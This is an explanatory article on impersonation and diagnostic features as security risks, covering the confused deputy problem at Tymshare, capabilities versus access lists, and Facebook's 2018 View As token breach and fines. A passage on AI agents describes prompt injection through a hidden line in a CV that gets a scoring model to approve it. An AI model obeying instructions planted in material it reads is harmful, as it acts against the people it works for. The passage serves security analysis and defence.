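# Diagnostic and impersonation features as attack surfaces in AI agent systems

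## Features that act as, test or inspect a user's access

Diagnostic and impersonation features let one person see, test or record how a computer system behaves for another. Administrators, support staff and developers use them to find out why a customer cannot open a page, whether a new employee can read the payroll, or what a program was doing when it crashed. These features handle other people's credentials or act with their authority, and several have leaked both. Software for building AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, now includes similar features.

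Some of these features let a person run or preview a system as a chosen user or role would experience it, which is called role simulation. On Canvas, a platform schools and universities use to run their courses, an administrator can open a student's profile, choose to act as that student, and see the screens the student would see. According to Canvas' *How do I act as another user in an account?*, the administrator needs no password for this and can take any action the student could take. Everyone else on the platform sees those actions as the student's own.

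Other features test what an account may do. A Canvas teacher can switch to Student View, which creates a fictional Test Student in the course instead of using a real student's account. Uppsala University's *Student View* explains that the Test Student has the same access as a real student, and recommends that teachers submit assignments and take quizzes as the Test Student to catch pages they forgot to publish. However, Canvas' *How do I view a course as a test student* lists functions that do not work for the Test Student, including the inbox, groups and peer reviews. The teacher can reset the test data at any time, but interactions with real students, such as a reply in a class discussion, remain in the course.

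The remaining features record or inspect faults. For example, a program that crashes may offer to send a report to its maker. The report may contain a trace, which lists the program's last steps, or a memory dump, which copies what the program had in memory when it crashed. The dump can include any password or key that was in memory.

### Logins, sessions and access tokens

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. For example, a server authenticates a student by checking their password, then applies authorization by showing only that student's grades. An impersonation feature separates the two steps, because an administrator logs in with their own account and the server then applies another user's permissions.

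After a user logs in, the server opens a session, a period in which it treats requests from that browser as coming from the same person, so the user doesn't have to type a password for every page. The browser usually identifies itself by sending back a string that the server issued at login. Programs can similarly use an access token, a string that a service accepts in place of a password as proof that its holder may act for a given account.

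*RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes how a program gets and uses a bearer token under OAuth, a family of internet standards that lets people authorize one program to use their account on another. The program first asks the account's owner for permission, then exchanges that permission for a token at an authorization server. It presents the token to the server that holds the data, which checks the token and answers the request. The token can limit what its holder may do and for how long. In the document's sample response, it lasts one hour.

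The tokens in that document are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it as fully as its owner can. The receiving server checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but it does not require a cryptographic key that only the rightful holder would have, so it cannot distinguish a thief from the owner. A strong password or a second login step gives no protection at this point, because the login is already over.

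Bearer tokens are a particular problem for diagnostic features because anyone who can read a log or memory dump containing one can use it until it expires. Jones and Hardt advised against putting tokens in web addresses, largely because servers are so likely to log the address.

### Impersonation and delegation

In computer security, "impersonation" can mean either fraud or an arrangement that the system's owner has approved. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the OAuth standard for exchanging one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When party A impersonates user B to reach a service on B's behalf, A receives all the rights that B has within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". Under delegation, A keeps a separate identity and is identified to the service as acting for B. The standard calls a delegation token, which typically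 names both parties, a composite token.

Suppose Priya rings a shop's help desk because she cannot change her delivery address, and Sam, who works there, changes it for her. If the shop's system uses impersonation and keeps no other record, the log reads "Priya changed the address at 10:42". If it uses delegation, the log can read "Sam, acting for Priya, changed the address at 10:42". The difference matters if a parcel goes missing three weeks later and somebody has to find out who changed the address. The impersonation log leads only to Priya, but with the delegation log the shop can trace the change to Sam, or to whoever had got hold of Sam's login, and look up every other account accessed with that login.

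Real products mix the two. *Masquerading*, from Canvas's maker Instructure, tells developers that a call on behalf of another user behaves as if that user had made it with their own access token, even if they have none. Permission checks also run against the target user. That is impersonation, yet Canvas logs both the calling user and the target. Jones and colleagues allow for this, noting that parts of an identity system may have information that an impersonation is happening, though the standard doesn't require it. *Act As User*, from the school platform company StrongMind, warns administrators that lessons, submitted assignments and page views will be logged as if the user had performed them, so someone with only that log could not tell a pupil's homework from an administrator's test.

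The standard allows an impersonation token that works only for certain actions, for a short time, or once. But if the owner revokes the original token, the token issued in exchange for it may keep working, because passing on a revocation is up to each implementation.

### Why the features need so much authority, and who checks them

Unlike an ordinary account, which opens one person's data, a feature that can show any user's view must be able to open everyone's. In Canvas, institutions can manage the permission to act as other users only from the top-level account. Canvas warns that people with this permission may be able to change grades and account settings and access information outside their own part of the institution.

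In Canvas, an administrator can act as another administrator only if they already hold all of that person's permissions. Otherwise, a junior administrator could gain a senior one's powers by picking a name from a list. Canvas also blocks changes to anything that requires or modifies a user's access token while someone else is acting as that user. Without this block, an administrator might leave the session with a token for a student's account that still worked after the session ended. Attackers obtained tokens through a preview feature in Facebook's 2018 "View As" breach.

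Fault recorders need a different kind of authority. The cause of a crash could be anywhere, so the recorder must be able to read whatever the main program reads, including secrets. A permission test proves little unless it uses real permissions. All of these features therefore let people use a program that may have more privileges than they do. A less privileged party can then get the program to use its privileges for that party's ends, which makes the program a confused deputy.

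There are reasons to suspect that these features get less review than the main product despite their authority, but the evidence is indirect. The clearest statement is in MITRE's *CWE-489*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. It describes entry points that developers add for debugging or testing and do not intend to ship, and attributes the risk to their being "not considered during design or testing". The entry doesn't measure how common the problem is, and it concerns leftover code rather than features such as support consoles, which are in the product on purpose.

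Researchers have counted review comments in a related case, test code, which developers write to check that the main, or production, code works. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews in six large open-source projects. When a proposed change included both production and test files, 35.9% of the production files received at least one review comment, compared with 26.7% of the test files. The odds of a comment were 1.54 times as high for production files. The paper repeated a 2018 study by Spadini and colleagues, which used a different review platform and found odds 1.90 times as high, even though the test files in that study were no less prone to defects than production files.

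When a change contained only one kind of file, the gap nearly closed, to 39.3% against 38.1%. That is consistent with reviewers having limited attention and focusing it on the main code when a change contains both. The projects also differed widely. TensorFlow's reviewers favoured test files very slightly, while in Visual Studio Code, a code editor, only 236 of 24,796 review comments concerned tests. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a research survey, reports that reviewers give less attention to test files and to build files, which control how a program is put together, and that they seldom discuss security.

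None of this measures diagnostic features. Test code mostly stays with the developers, whereas a support console runs in the live product on live data, so a company might well review the console more strictly. The claim that diagnostic features receive less review is a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by comparing how the same projects review administrative and debugging code with how they review customer-facing code. A list of breaches isn't enough to test it, because the list omits features that were never breached.

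### AI agents and the authority they carry

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes such a system as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. The model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the inputs, such as a search tool and the words to search for. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. The action therefore runs with whatever authority the software has, which may belong to the user, the person who built the agent, or the company.

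Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. The MCP project's examples include an assistant that reads a user's calendar and a company chatbot that queries several databases. In July 2026, the project put monthly downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

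MCP relies mainly on OAuth for authorization, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Agents therefore inherit an older system of access tokens and the need to keep those tokens from unauthorized parties. Under the July version of MCP, when an authorization server identifies itself in a reply, the connecting program must now check that identity before obtaining a token. The program also may not reuse one server's client credentials at another. These rules make it harder to mix up servers, but they do not determine whether the agent should have had the authority at all.

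Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV instructing the model to approve it, and the model does. A language model receives commands and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whereas a database can keep the two apart by construction. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent the attack, and calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". On that view, an agent should be assessed by how much harm it could do with its authority once somebody has misled it.

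Two older safeguards bear on that question. A sandbox is an environment meant to keep code from reaching other systems. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. NIST lists least privilege among the ordinary cybersecurity practices that organizations already apply to their agents. This is difficult, and Booth and colleagues, also at NIST, ask how anyone can set the minimum permissions for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed. They also ask the industry about the help-desk problem, namely how a system should handle an agent acting on a person's behalf and how its logs can be used to trace an action to the human who authorized it. Their paper is a draft that requests comments, and it treats these as open questions.

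Role simulation lets people who build AI agents preview an agent as a particular user or role would see it, and sandbox previews let them try it before release. AI developers also give outside assessors evaluator access, which is access to models, logs or internal systems to evaluate the models. Do these features carry the risks that similar features have carried elsewhere?

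## The 1970s compiler bug that defined the confused deputy

The first program to be called a confused deputy was a compiler with a debugging option. A compiler translates programmers' code into a form that a computer can run. Norm Hardy described this compiler in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It ran at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy wrote that the events had happened about eleven years earlier and called the story "nearly true", having changed some inessential details.

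### How Tymshare lost its billing file

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler ran with the customer's permissions, so it could write the output to any file the customer could write to.

Tymshare's staff also wanted to know which language features people used, so they changed the compiler to record this in a statistics file, STAT, which was also in SYSX. To let the compiler write to STAT, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

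SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler then asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler had a home files license, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The accident involved two functions for observing software. The customer used a debugging option, and the compiler had its license only because Tymshare was collecting usage statistics. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) leaves out the debugging option and has the customer name the billing file as the destination for the compiled program.

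### The fixes Hardy rejected and the one Tymshare tried

Hardy argued that the debugging code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the license, even though nobody had changed the code in between. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it was not clear what to change.

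Each way of restricting where the compiler could write debugging output had problems. Hardy rejected limiting output to the customer's own directory because customers had good reasons to send it elsewhere. Blocking output to SYSX would have been difficult because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Blocking only the name BILL would have left other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, and the programmers would have had to change the compiler whenever someone added another.

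Tymshare instead added a call to the operating system that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now open STAT under its license and the debugging file under the customer's permissions. If a customer gave BILL as the debugging file, the operating system would refuse to open it.

This solved the original problem, but some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of permission other than file access. Hardy saw no obvious way to generalize the call, and the changes spread through the system. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down. Each clause that let programs open a new class of files made some previously secure program insecure, and each restriction broke some legitimate program.

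### Ambient authority and capabilities

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one applied to a request. It used the license to write statistics and the customer's permissions to write debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only the file's name. The operating system granted the request if either source allowed it.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), called this kind of permission ambient authority, which they defined as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". It applies automatically to whatever a program names. In Unix, their example, a program opens a file by giving its name, without choosing a credential to present with the request. They compared ambient authority to a building whose doors have no keys and open for the right people.

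The table below shows who could write to which file at Tymshare.

| | STAT | BILL | Customer's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | no | no | yes |
| Compiler, run by that customer | yes | yes | yes |

The operating system applied these permissions correctly. The compiler had permission to write to BILL, and the table has no place to record that it was writing for a customer who lacked that permission.

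Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and authorizes its use. Under this design, the compiler would work as follows:

1. Tymshare gives the compiler a capability for STAT, in place of a license for the whole directory.
2. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it.
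3. The compiler writes statistics using Tymshare's capability and debugging output using the customer's.

A customer who cannot write to BILL has no capability for that file, so the customer cannot pass one to the compiler. Typing the file's name has no effect, because a name alone no longer opens a file.

Narrowing the license to cover only STAT would have protected BILL, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and overwritten the statistics. Hardy raised this in an aside, and it shows why least privilege does not solve the problem. It limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still misuse whatever authority it needs for its own work. Alan Karp, a capability advocate, made a similar point in *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a March 2026 discussion that Miller had started. He wrote that people he works with on AI agent safety often mistake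 the problem for a bug in the deputy.

The protection capabilities offer still depends on how programmers use them. Miller and colleagues imagined a compiler with one key for writing billing records and another, from the customer, for writing debugging output. If the compiler tries every key until one opens the file, the customer can name BILL as the debugging output file and the attack works again. The compiler has to keep track of what each key is for, which is easier when the key arrives with the request.

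Hardy also reported that capability-based systems performed very well and were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access control lists, which are kept with each resource and record who may use it. Hardy was the senior architect at Key Logic, which developed the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, and his paper includes no measurements to support the comparison.

### The formal condition

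Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a definition that does not depend on compilers or files. It treats a privilege as a pair (o, r), where o is an operation, such as writing, and r is a resource, such as a file. Priv(U) is the set of privileges that a user U has, and Priv(D) is the set that a deputy D has. A confused deputy occurs when all of the following hold:

1. The user lacks the privilege: (o, r) ∉ Priv(U).
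2. The deputy has it: (o, r) ∈ Priv(D).
3. The user sends the deputy a request.
4. As a consequence of that request, the deputy performs o on r.

At Tymshare, the compiler's home files license let it write to the file BILL, which the customer did not have permission to do. The customer asked the compiler to put debugging output in BILL, and the compiler did so.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes much the same condition in AI agents. In its example, a user without access to a personnel database asks an agent for all employee salaries, and the agent retrieves them with its own access.

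Taken literally, though, the four conditions also cover the compiler's ordinary, legitimate work. Customers could not write to STAT themselves, but every run they requested caused the compiler to write there. Gallo therefore adds two tests, which ask whether the request specified the target and whether the person making it was entitled to cause the action. The customer did not choose STAT, so the compiler was writing statistics there for its own purposes. A shopper who pays through a payment gateway chooses where the money goes and has no direct power over the bank's systems, but is entitled to cause the payment. The customer who named BILL chose the target but was not entitled to have anything written there.

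Karp uses a shorter definition, which he repeated in July 2026 in a thread called *Confused deputy*: "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else." This version is easier to remember and explains why the file name mattered so much, but it leaves out entitlement, so it would also cover the payment gateway.

### Can access lists do the same job?

Miller and colleagues wrote their paper partly to rebut the belief that access lists and capabilities are equivalent. The table of Tymshare's permissions shows why people might think so. The same entries can be read by column, as each file's access list, or by row, as a list of what each party could do. Some textbooks present capabilities as these rows.

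They replied that such a table leaves out how a program refers to a resource. In an access-list system, the program supplies a name and the system looks up the permission separately, so one party can choose the file while another party's permission opens it. In the kind of capability system they defend, the reference is itself the permission. Rajani and colleagues later proved, for a small model programming language, that the two approaches differ. Every program that could run under their capability rules could also run under their access-control rules, but not the reverse.

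In *ACLs Don't* (2009), Tyler Close made the stronger claim that access lists cannot make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two parties, because the system does not keep the necessary information as a message passes from one party to the next. At Tymshare, the operating system received the compiler's request with no record that the customer had supplied the file name. Close applied the argument to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches the visitor's login automatically, and the site accepts the request as the visitor's own.

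The USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*, as Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread*, and Close's page for *ACLs Don't* lists a rejection from the 2009 Oakland security conference.

Access-control systems can keep some of the information that Close said they lose. One method, stack inspection, checks every program in the chain of calls that led to a request. According to *Stack Inspection*, a paper on the theory of the method, the basic version allows an action only if everyone in the chain has permission. If Tymshare had counted the customer as part of the chain, the system would have refused to open BILL, but also STAT, which the customer could not write either. The full version therefore lets trusted code override the check and take responsibility for a particular permission. The paper's example is a system function that needs to write a log file for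 performance debugging. A programmer must still decide correctly where to use the override, which brings back much of the difficulty with switching hats.

*Beyond Stack Inspection* points out that stack inspection also misses code that has finished running and left the call stack, even though that code may have affected what happens next. Checking all the code that has run is safe, but it may block a legitimate action merely because less trusted code ran earlier. The paper proposes checking only the code responsible for the action.

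Other critics doubted that the comparison was fair. In *Do capabilities work?*, a 2015 exchange with Ben Laurie, Jerry Leichter complained that Miller and colleagues allowed extensions to capabilities but did not consider extended access lists, and that they chose examples that suited capabilities. His example was a file that only people working in Area 51 may open. An access-list system can check where someone works when they try to open the file, whereas a capability system would seem to need to find and update everyone's capabilities whenever the staff changes. Laurie replied that a capability system could give the file's capability to a small program that checks each request. That works, but the result looks much like an access list, as Leichter had anticipated.

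In a thread named after *Capability Myths Demolished*, Bill Frantz (2015) denied that the paper relied on extensions, arguing that systems of the kind it defends had existed since the 1970s. Peter Gutmann objected in the same thread that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions prove little about deployed systems. Rob Meijer (2015) answered that access lists can express some rules that they cannot enforce, such as a rule against delegation. After about a decade of trying to use capabilities in real systems, he thought that few useful policies could be enforced only with access lists. Meijer was drawing on his own experience, and neither he nor Gutmann offered data.

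In a discussion of web standards, Maciej Stachowiak (2009) of Apple wrote that formal differences might not outweigh everything else in a particular case. Websites already relied on cookies to keep people logged in, and he knew of no practical replacement. Adam Barth knew of no experiment or measurement that could settle the question, and he warned against mixing the two approaches in one system. Hardy, who took the other side, had also seen systems suffer from combining them.

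### What capabilities leave unsolved

Rajani and colleagues developed what they believed was the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. A program meets the definition if, for every resource an attacker wants to alter, the attacker either cannot affect its final contents or could have written those contents directly. In their model, capabilities prevent the attack on the compiler but not every attack the definition covers.

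Suppose an attacker can edit one file but not another, and a trusted program copies text from the first file into the second. The attacker controls only what the program writes and never names the second file, for which the program already has a capability. In this model, capabilities guarantee safety if trusted programs never obtain capabilities for the resources at risk, but Rajani and colleagues concede that this condition rules out almost all practical programs.

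They propose tracking provenance by labelling each piece of data according to the least trusted source that influenced it. The system then refuses to write data with a low-trust label to a protected resource. In their retelling, unlike in Hardy's account, the compiler also records each customer's charges in the billing file. Customers legitimately affect those charges, for example by submitting a longer program, so the rule needs an exception, and a programmer must mark the places where such influence is intended.

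Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a confused deputy. By Karp's definition, the copying program is not one, because nobody else designated the protected file. But capability advocates accept that even this narrower problem can occur in a capability system. In the July 2026 thread, William Leslie gave the example of a deputy that keeps its capabilities in a table and lets a client choose one by name. Miller wrote in the same thread that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate resources, but that many normal deputies would not meet this strict condition.

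Gallo accepts that a capability ties authority to a request for a single step. In a longer chain of programs, one program may hold capabilities from several people and use one person's capability on another's request. Gallo proposes passing a set of permissions along with each request, which later programs can reduce but never enlarge. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) extends this model by also limiting the kinds of execution in which the original authority may continue. Even with both restrictions, the system must still distinguish a program's own work from a customer's. Gallo leaves open how to stop a misled program from treating a customer's request as its own business, which would let it write to BILL under the exception meant for STAT.

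Another approach is to check the code itself. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026) describes rules that require each trusted function to specify how trusted its callers must be, and proves that programs following these rules are free from confused deputy attacks as the paper defines them. Researchers are also adapting capabilities to AI agents, as in *AgentCap* (2026).

The evidence supports Hardy on the compiler bug. Capabilities can stop the attack, but an access list that considers only the program making the request cannot. An access-control system that also tracks who caused the request can stop it too, so the choice between the two approaches matters less than whether that information is available when access is checked.

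### Three questions for later cases

Hardy's case suggests three questions about any similar failure: who asked for the action, whose authority the system used, and which check should have compared the two. At Tymshare, a customer asked the compiler to write output to the file BILL, and the system used the compiler's home files license to allow it. The operating system should have compared the customer's request with that license when it opened the file, but it checked only whether the compiler could write there.

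## Facebook's View As breach, 2018 to 2024

Facebook's View As feature let users see their own profile as it looked to someone else, so they could check that their privacy settings worked. For example, someone who had hidden their holiday photos from a colleague could view the profile as that colleague and make sure the photos didn't appear. This was role simulation, but unlike the Canvas feature for acting as a student, it was open to ordinary users as well as administrators.

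One version of View As showed users how their profile looked to people who weren't their Facebook friends, and the other, "View as Specific Person", showed how it looked to a particular person. In September 2018, attackers used View As to steal access tokens for about 30 million accounts. Guy Rosen, then a vice president at Facebook, announced the breach on 28 September in *Security Update* (2018).

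### The three bugs

Pedro Canahuati, Facebook's vice president for security and privacy engineering, added technical details to Rosen's post later that day. View As should have been view-only, so nothing on the page should have let the viewer post or change anything. Canahuati described three bugs:

1. View As left a posting box on the page. It was the version of the box that people use to wish a friend happy birthday, and it offered the option of posting a video.
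2. The video uploader generated an access token with the permissions of Facebook's mobile app, which it should not have done. Facebook had introduced this version of the uploader in July 2017.
3. When the uploader appeared inside View As, it generated the token for the person being simulated instead of the viewer.

Suppose Nadia views her own profile as her friend Tom would see it. The page includes the birthday box, which loads the video uploader, and the uploader generates a token for Tom's account. The token is in the page's HTML, the code Nadia's browser receives to display the page, so she can read it. She can then use Facebook as Tom without needing his password or any mistake on his part.

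Canahuati attributed the vulnerability to the combination of the three bugs. The table below shows what each bug would have done without the other two, as inferred from that account.

| Bug | Likely effect on its own |
|---|---|
| Posting box left in View As | Nadia sees an option to post a video on a page meant only for viewing, but gets no token for Tom's account. |
| Uploader generates a token with the mobile app's permissions | Nadia gets an unnecessarily powerful token for her own account, which she already controls. |
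| Token generated for the person being simulated | Nothing happens, because the uploader never appears in View As. |

Fixing either the first or the third bug would have stopped the theft. The effect of fixing only the second is less clear, because Canahuati doesn't say whether the uploader needed a token at all. If it didn't, removing the token would also have stopped the attack. If it needed a token that only allowed video uploads, Nadia would still have received a token for Tom's account, but she could have done much less with it.

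Rosen traced the vulnerability to the July 2017 change to the uploader. As with Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, a change intended for one purpose made another feature unsafe. The comparison is incomplete because Facebook did not say when the other two bugs first appeared or whether anyone had checked View As when the uploader changed.

### How the attack spread

The vulnerability existed for about fourteen months before Facebook found it. According to *An Update on the Security Issue* (Rosen, 2018), Facebook started to investigate after seeing an unusual spike in activity that began on 14 September 2018. On 25 September, its staff determined that the spike was an attack and identified the vulnerability. Ireland's data protection regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2024), specified that the unusual activity was in video uploads. Each token the attackers stole came from the video uploader,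 so the thefts produced the traffic that Facebook noticed.

The two accounts differ on when the attack ended. Rosen wrote that Facebook closed the vulnerability within two days of identifying it, which would be by 27 September. The Data Protection Commission gives 28 September as the last day attackers exploited it.

The attackers started with accounts they already controlled. They used View As to get tokens for those accounts' friends, used the tokens to get into the friends' accounts, and then did the same to the friends' own friends. They automated this and reached about 400,000 people. They then used some of these people's friend lists to steal tokens for about 30 million people.

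The first 400,000 people had more of their information exposed than most of the others. The attackers' program loaded each of these people's profiles as its owner would see it, including posts, friends, groups and the names of recent Messenger conversations. The attackers could not read messages, except those sent to any Facebook Page the account's owner administered, such as a page for a business.

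Rosen divided the 30 million people into three groups:

- For 15 million, the attackers accessed names and contact details, meaning a phone number, an email address or both.
- For 14 million, they also accessed other profile details, such as religion, relationship status and date of birth. These included the last ten places where the person had checked in or been tagged, and their fifteen most recent searches.
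- For 1 million, they accessed no information.

The attackers could have used the tokens to take over accounts, but Facebook described them mainly as collecting information. Rosen reported that the attack did not include Instagram, WhatsApp, payments or other companies' apps. He did not say who was responsible, because the FBI had asked Facebook not to discuss it. He also had not ruled out smaller attacks that used the same vulnerability.

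### Why the published figures differ

Facebook first reported that the breach affected almost 50 million accounts. It reset the access tokens for all of them, which made any stolen copies useless. As a precaution, it also reset the tokens for another 40 million accounts that someone had looked up with View As in the previous year. About 90 million people, many of them unaffected by the breach, therefore had to log in again to Facebook and to any apps they used through Facebook Login.

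Rosen told users that they did not need to change their passwords because Facebook had reset the tokens. However, the precautionary reset covered only one year of View As look-ups, and the vulnerability had existed since July 2017. Rosen did not explain in his post what happened to tokens that View As might have exposed in roughly the first two months.

Two weeks later, Facebook lowered its estimate, saying it believed attackers had stolen tokens for about 30 million of the 50 million accounts. The Data Protection Commission put the total at approximately 29 million. The most likely explanation is that the regulator left out the 1 million people whose information the attackers never accessed, since the other two groups add up to 29 million. But the regulator describes its 29 million as accounts the attackers could log on to, which should also be true of the remaining million.

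About 3 million of the accounts were in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report* (2025) gives a more precise figure of 2.8 million.

### The version of View As that returned

Facebook turned off View As completely when it announced the breach. On 14 May 2019, after a security review, it restored the version that shows how a profile looks to people who are not the user's friends, but not "View as Specific Person". In a note added to his original post, Rosen wrote that the breach had not affected the restored version and that it had been significantly more popular than the other.

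The change made View As less useful because users could no longer check directly whether a particular colleague or former partner could see a post. They could still check what strangers could see. Some people may have most wanted the check that was removed, even if fewer used it.

It also removed a source of risk, because a preview for people who are not friends does not have to simulate any particular account. If a posting box appeared on that page by mistake, there would be no simulated user whose token the uploader could generate. Facebook had already fixed the three bugs by then, so the change gave extra protection against similar bugs in future. Rosen's note doesn't give this as the reason, and the removed version's lower popularity might have been enough for Facebook to drop it.

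### The Irish regulator's decisions

Facebook's parent company, now named Meta, has its regional headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is its lead privacy regulator in the EU. The Commission opened two inquiries in October 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It adopted its decisions on 12 December 2024 and imposed fines totalling €251 million. The Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* sets out the findings.

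| GDPR article | Finding | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 33(3) | Meta's notification of the breach left out information it could and should have included. | €8 million |
| 33(5) | Meta did not document the facts of the breach at the time. | €3 million |
| 25(1) | Meta did not build adequate data protection into the design of its systems. | €130 million |
| 25(2) | The tokens gave broader access to personal data than their purpose required. | €110 million |

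The two findings about design account for €240 million, or about 96% of the total. Article 25(1) requires companies to use appropriate technical and organizational measures to protect personal data by design. The Commission concluded that Meta had failed to make its processing secure against attack. It also found that, apart from the vulnerabilities attributable to the tokens, Meta had failed to use "alternative and more appropriate measures", so the company's failure went beyond the three bugs. The Commission did not name these measures in its summary, which therefore gives other developers little guidance on what Meta should have done.

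The finding under Article 25(2) is easier to apply. The article requires a company to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. A video uploader does not need a token that gives access to someone's whole profile, and the Commission found that the tokens gave "unnecessarily broad access" for the processing in which Meta used them. This reasoning is close to the principle of least privilege, and under it Meta would seem to have infringed Article 25(2) even if the uploader had always given the token to the right person.

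Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner, stressed that a Facebook profile may contain information about a person's religion, politics or sexual life that they want to disclose only in particular circumstances. People used View As to check this kind of disclosure. The Commission also found that the infringements contributed to a risk of fraud, identity theft and spam, including for children.

The smaller fines concern what Meta told the regulator. Meta notified the Commission on 28 September 2018, within the 72 hours that the GDPR allows, but the notification omitted information Meta already had about the breach's timeline and cause, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Data Protection Enforcement In Ireland* (2025). Some of that information appeared in public statements made on Meta's behalf, and the Commission inferred from this that Meta knew it was important. Meta had compiled its internal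 record of the breach to answer the Commission's questions instead of writing down events as they happened.

The Commission did not find against Meta over certain other details, because it accepted that Meta could not yet have supplied them when it sent the notification. The other European regulators could have objected to the draft decisions, but none did.

### Meta's appeal

Meta said it would appeal. The company said it had fixed the problem as soon as it identified it and had informed the people affected, ABC News reported in *Facebook owner hit with 251 million euros in fines*. Most of the fine, however, was for how Meta had designed its systems before the attack rather than for a slow response.

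In January 2025, Meta filed two cases in Ireland's High Court. The Irish Examiner's *Meta takes Ireland's data watchdog to court over fine for breach* reported that the cases were understood to challenge the €251 million decisions. The Commission cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and cannot ask for confirmation while the company is appealing. Companies had paid only €19.9 million of the fines the Commission issued between 2020 and October 2024.

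A dispute about what kind of appeal Irish law allows then slowed the case. LinkedIn, which was appealing a separate fine, had obtained a trial of several preliminary questions, including how closely the court should review the Commission's decisions and whether it could consider new evidence. Meta asked for a trial of the same questions in two of its own appeals. The High Court refused on 31 October 2025, partly because a second trial would duplicate the first. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not name the decisions under appeal, but one of the case numbers dates from 2025, which fits the January filing.

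In 2026, the High Court ruled on LinkedIn's questions. Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision* reported that the judge rejected the Commission's argument that one of the two routes of appeal excludes new evidence, so the court can decide whether to admit it. If the same approach applies to Meta, it could ask the court to consider evidence about the design of View As that the Commission never saw. Neither ruling decided whether the Commission was right about the breach.

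### Was Facebook's server a confused deputy?

Judged by the three questions from Hardy's case, the breach looks like a confused deputy. An attacker asked for a preview, Facebook's server used its own power to issue tokens for any account, and no effective check compared the person who would receive the token with the person it was for. The server therefore generated Tom's token in response to a request from an attacker who had no right to it.

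The breach also passes Gallo's two other tests for excluding legitimate services. The attacker specified the target in the request by choosing Tom as the person to simulate. Users were entitled to see their own profile as Tom would see it, but not to obtain a token for Tom's account.

Unlike the Tymshare customer, who requested the action that caused the damage, a View As user asked only to see a page. The uploader generated a token as a side effect, and the token belonged to the friend the user had selected for the preview. The deputy therefore misused a name that the user had supplied for a different, permitted purpose.

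A simpler explanation is that Facebook made an ordinary programming error. The uploader should have generated a token for Nadia, who was logged in, but it generated one for Tom. Programmers can make this mistake even in a system with well-designed permissions, and they can fix it by correcting the identity that the uploader uses. On this view, calling the server a confused deputy would add little to Canahuati's description of the third bug.

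Capabilities provide some support for this view. An access token resembles a capability for an account. If a server creates a capability for Tom's account and gives it to Nadia, the capability will work as designed and let her into his account. Nothing in the design stops a program that can create capabilities from giving one to the wrong person.

Which explanation fits better depends partly on how the uploader chose Tom. View As may have made Tom the "current user" while it built the page, and the uploader may simply have requested a token for the current user. The server would then have been dealing with two people, the one logged in and the one being simulated, while the uploader's request would have allowed for only one. That would closely match Hardy's compiler, which had two sources of authority and no way to specify which applied. Alternatively, a programmer may have passed the wrong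 account identifier to the uploader, which would be a more ordinary mistake. Facebook's account gives the result but not the mechanism, so it does not settle the question.

The two explanations suggest different repairs. If the problem was only a wrong identity, correcting the uploader is enough, but if the server was a confused deputy, Facebook should also have the server compare the account named in each token with the logged-in account before issuing it. That check would have blocked the theft under either explanation, and it would also protect against later features that make the same mistake inside a preview. The confused deputy explanation is therefore more useful for designing such a system, even though "wrong person" is a fair description of the bug.

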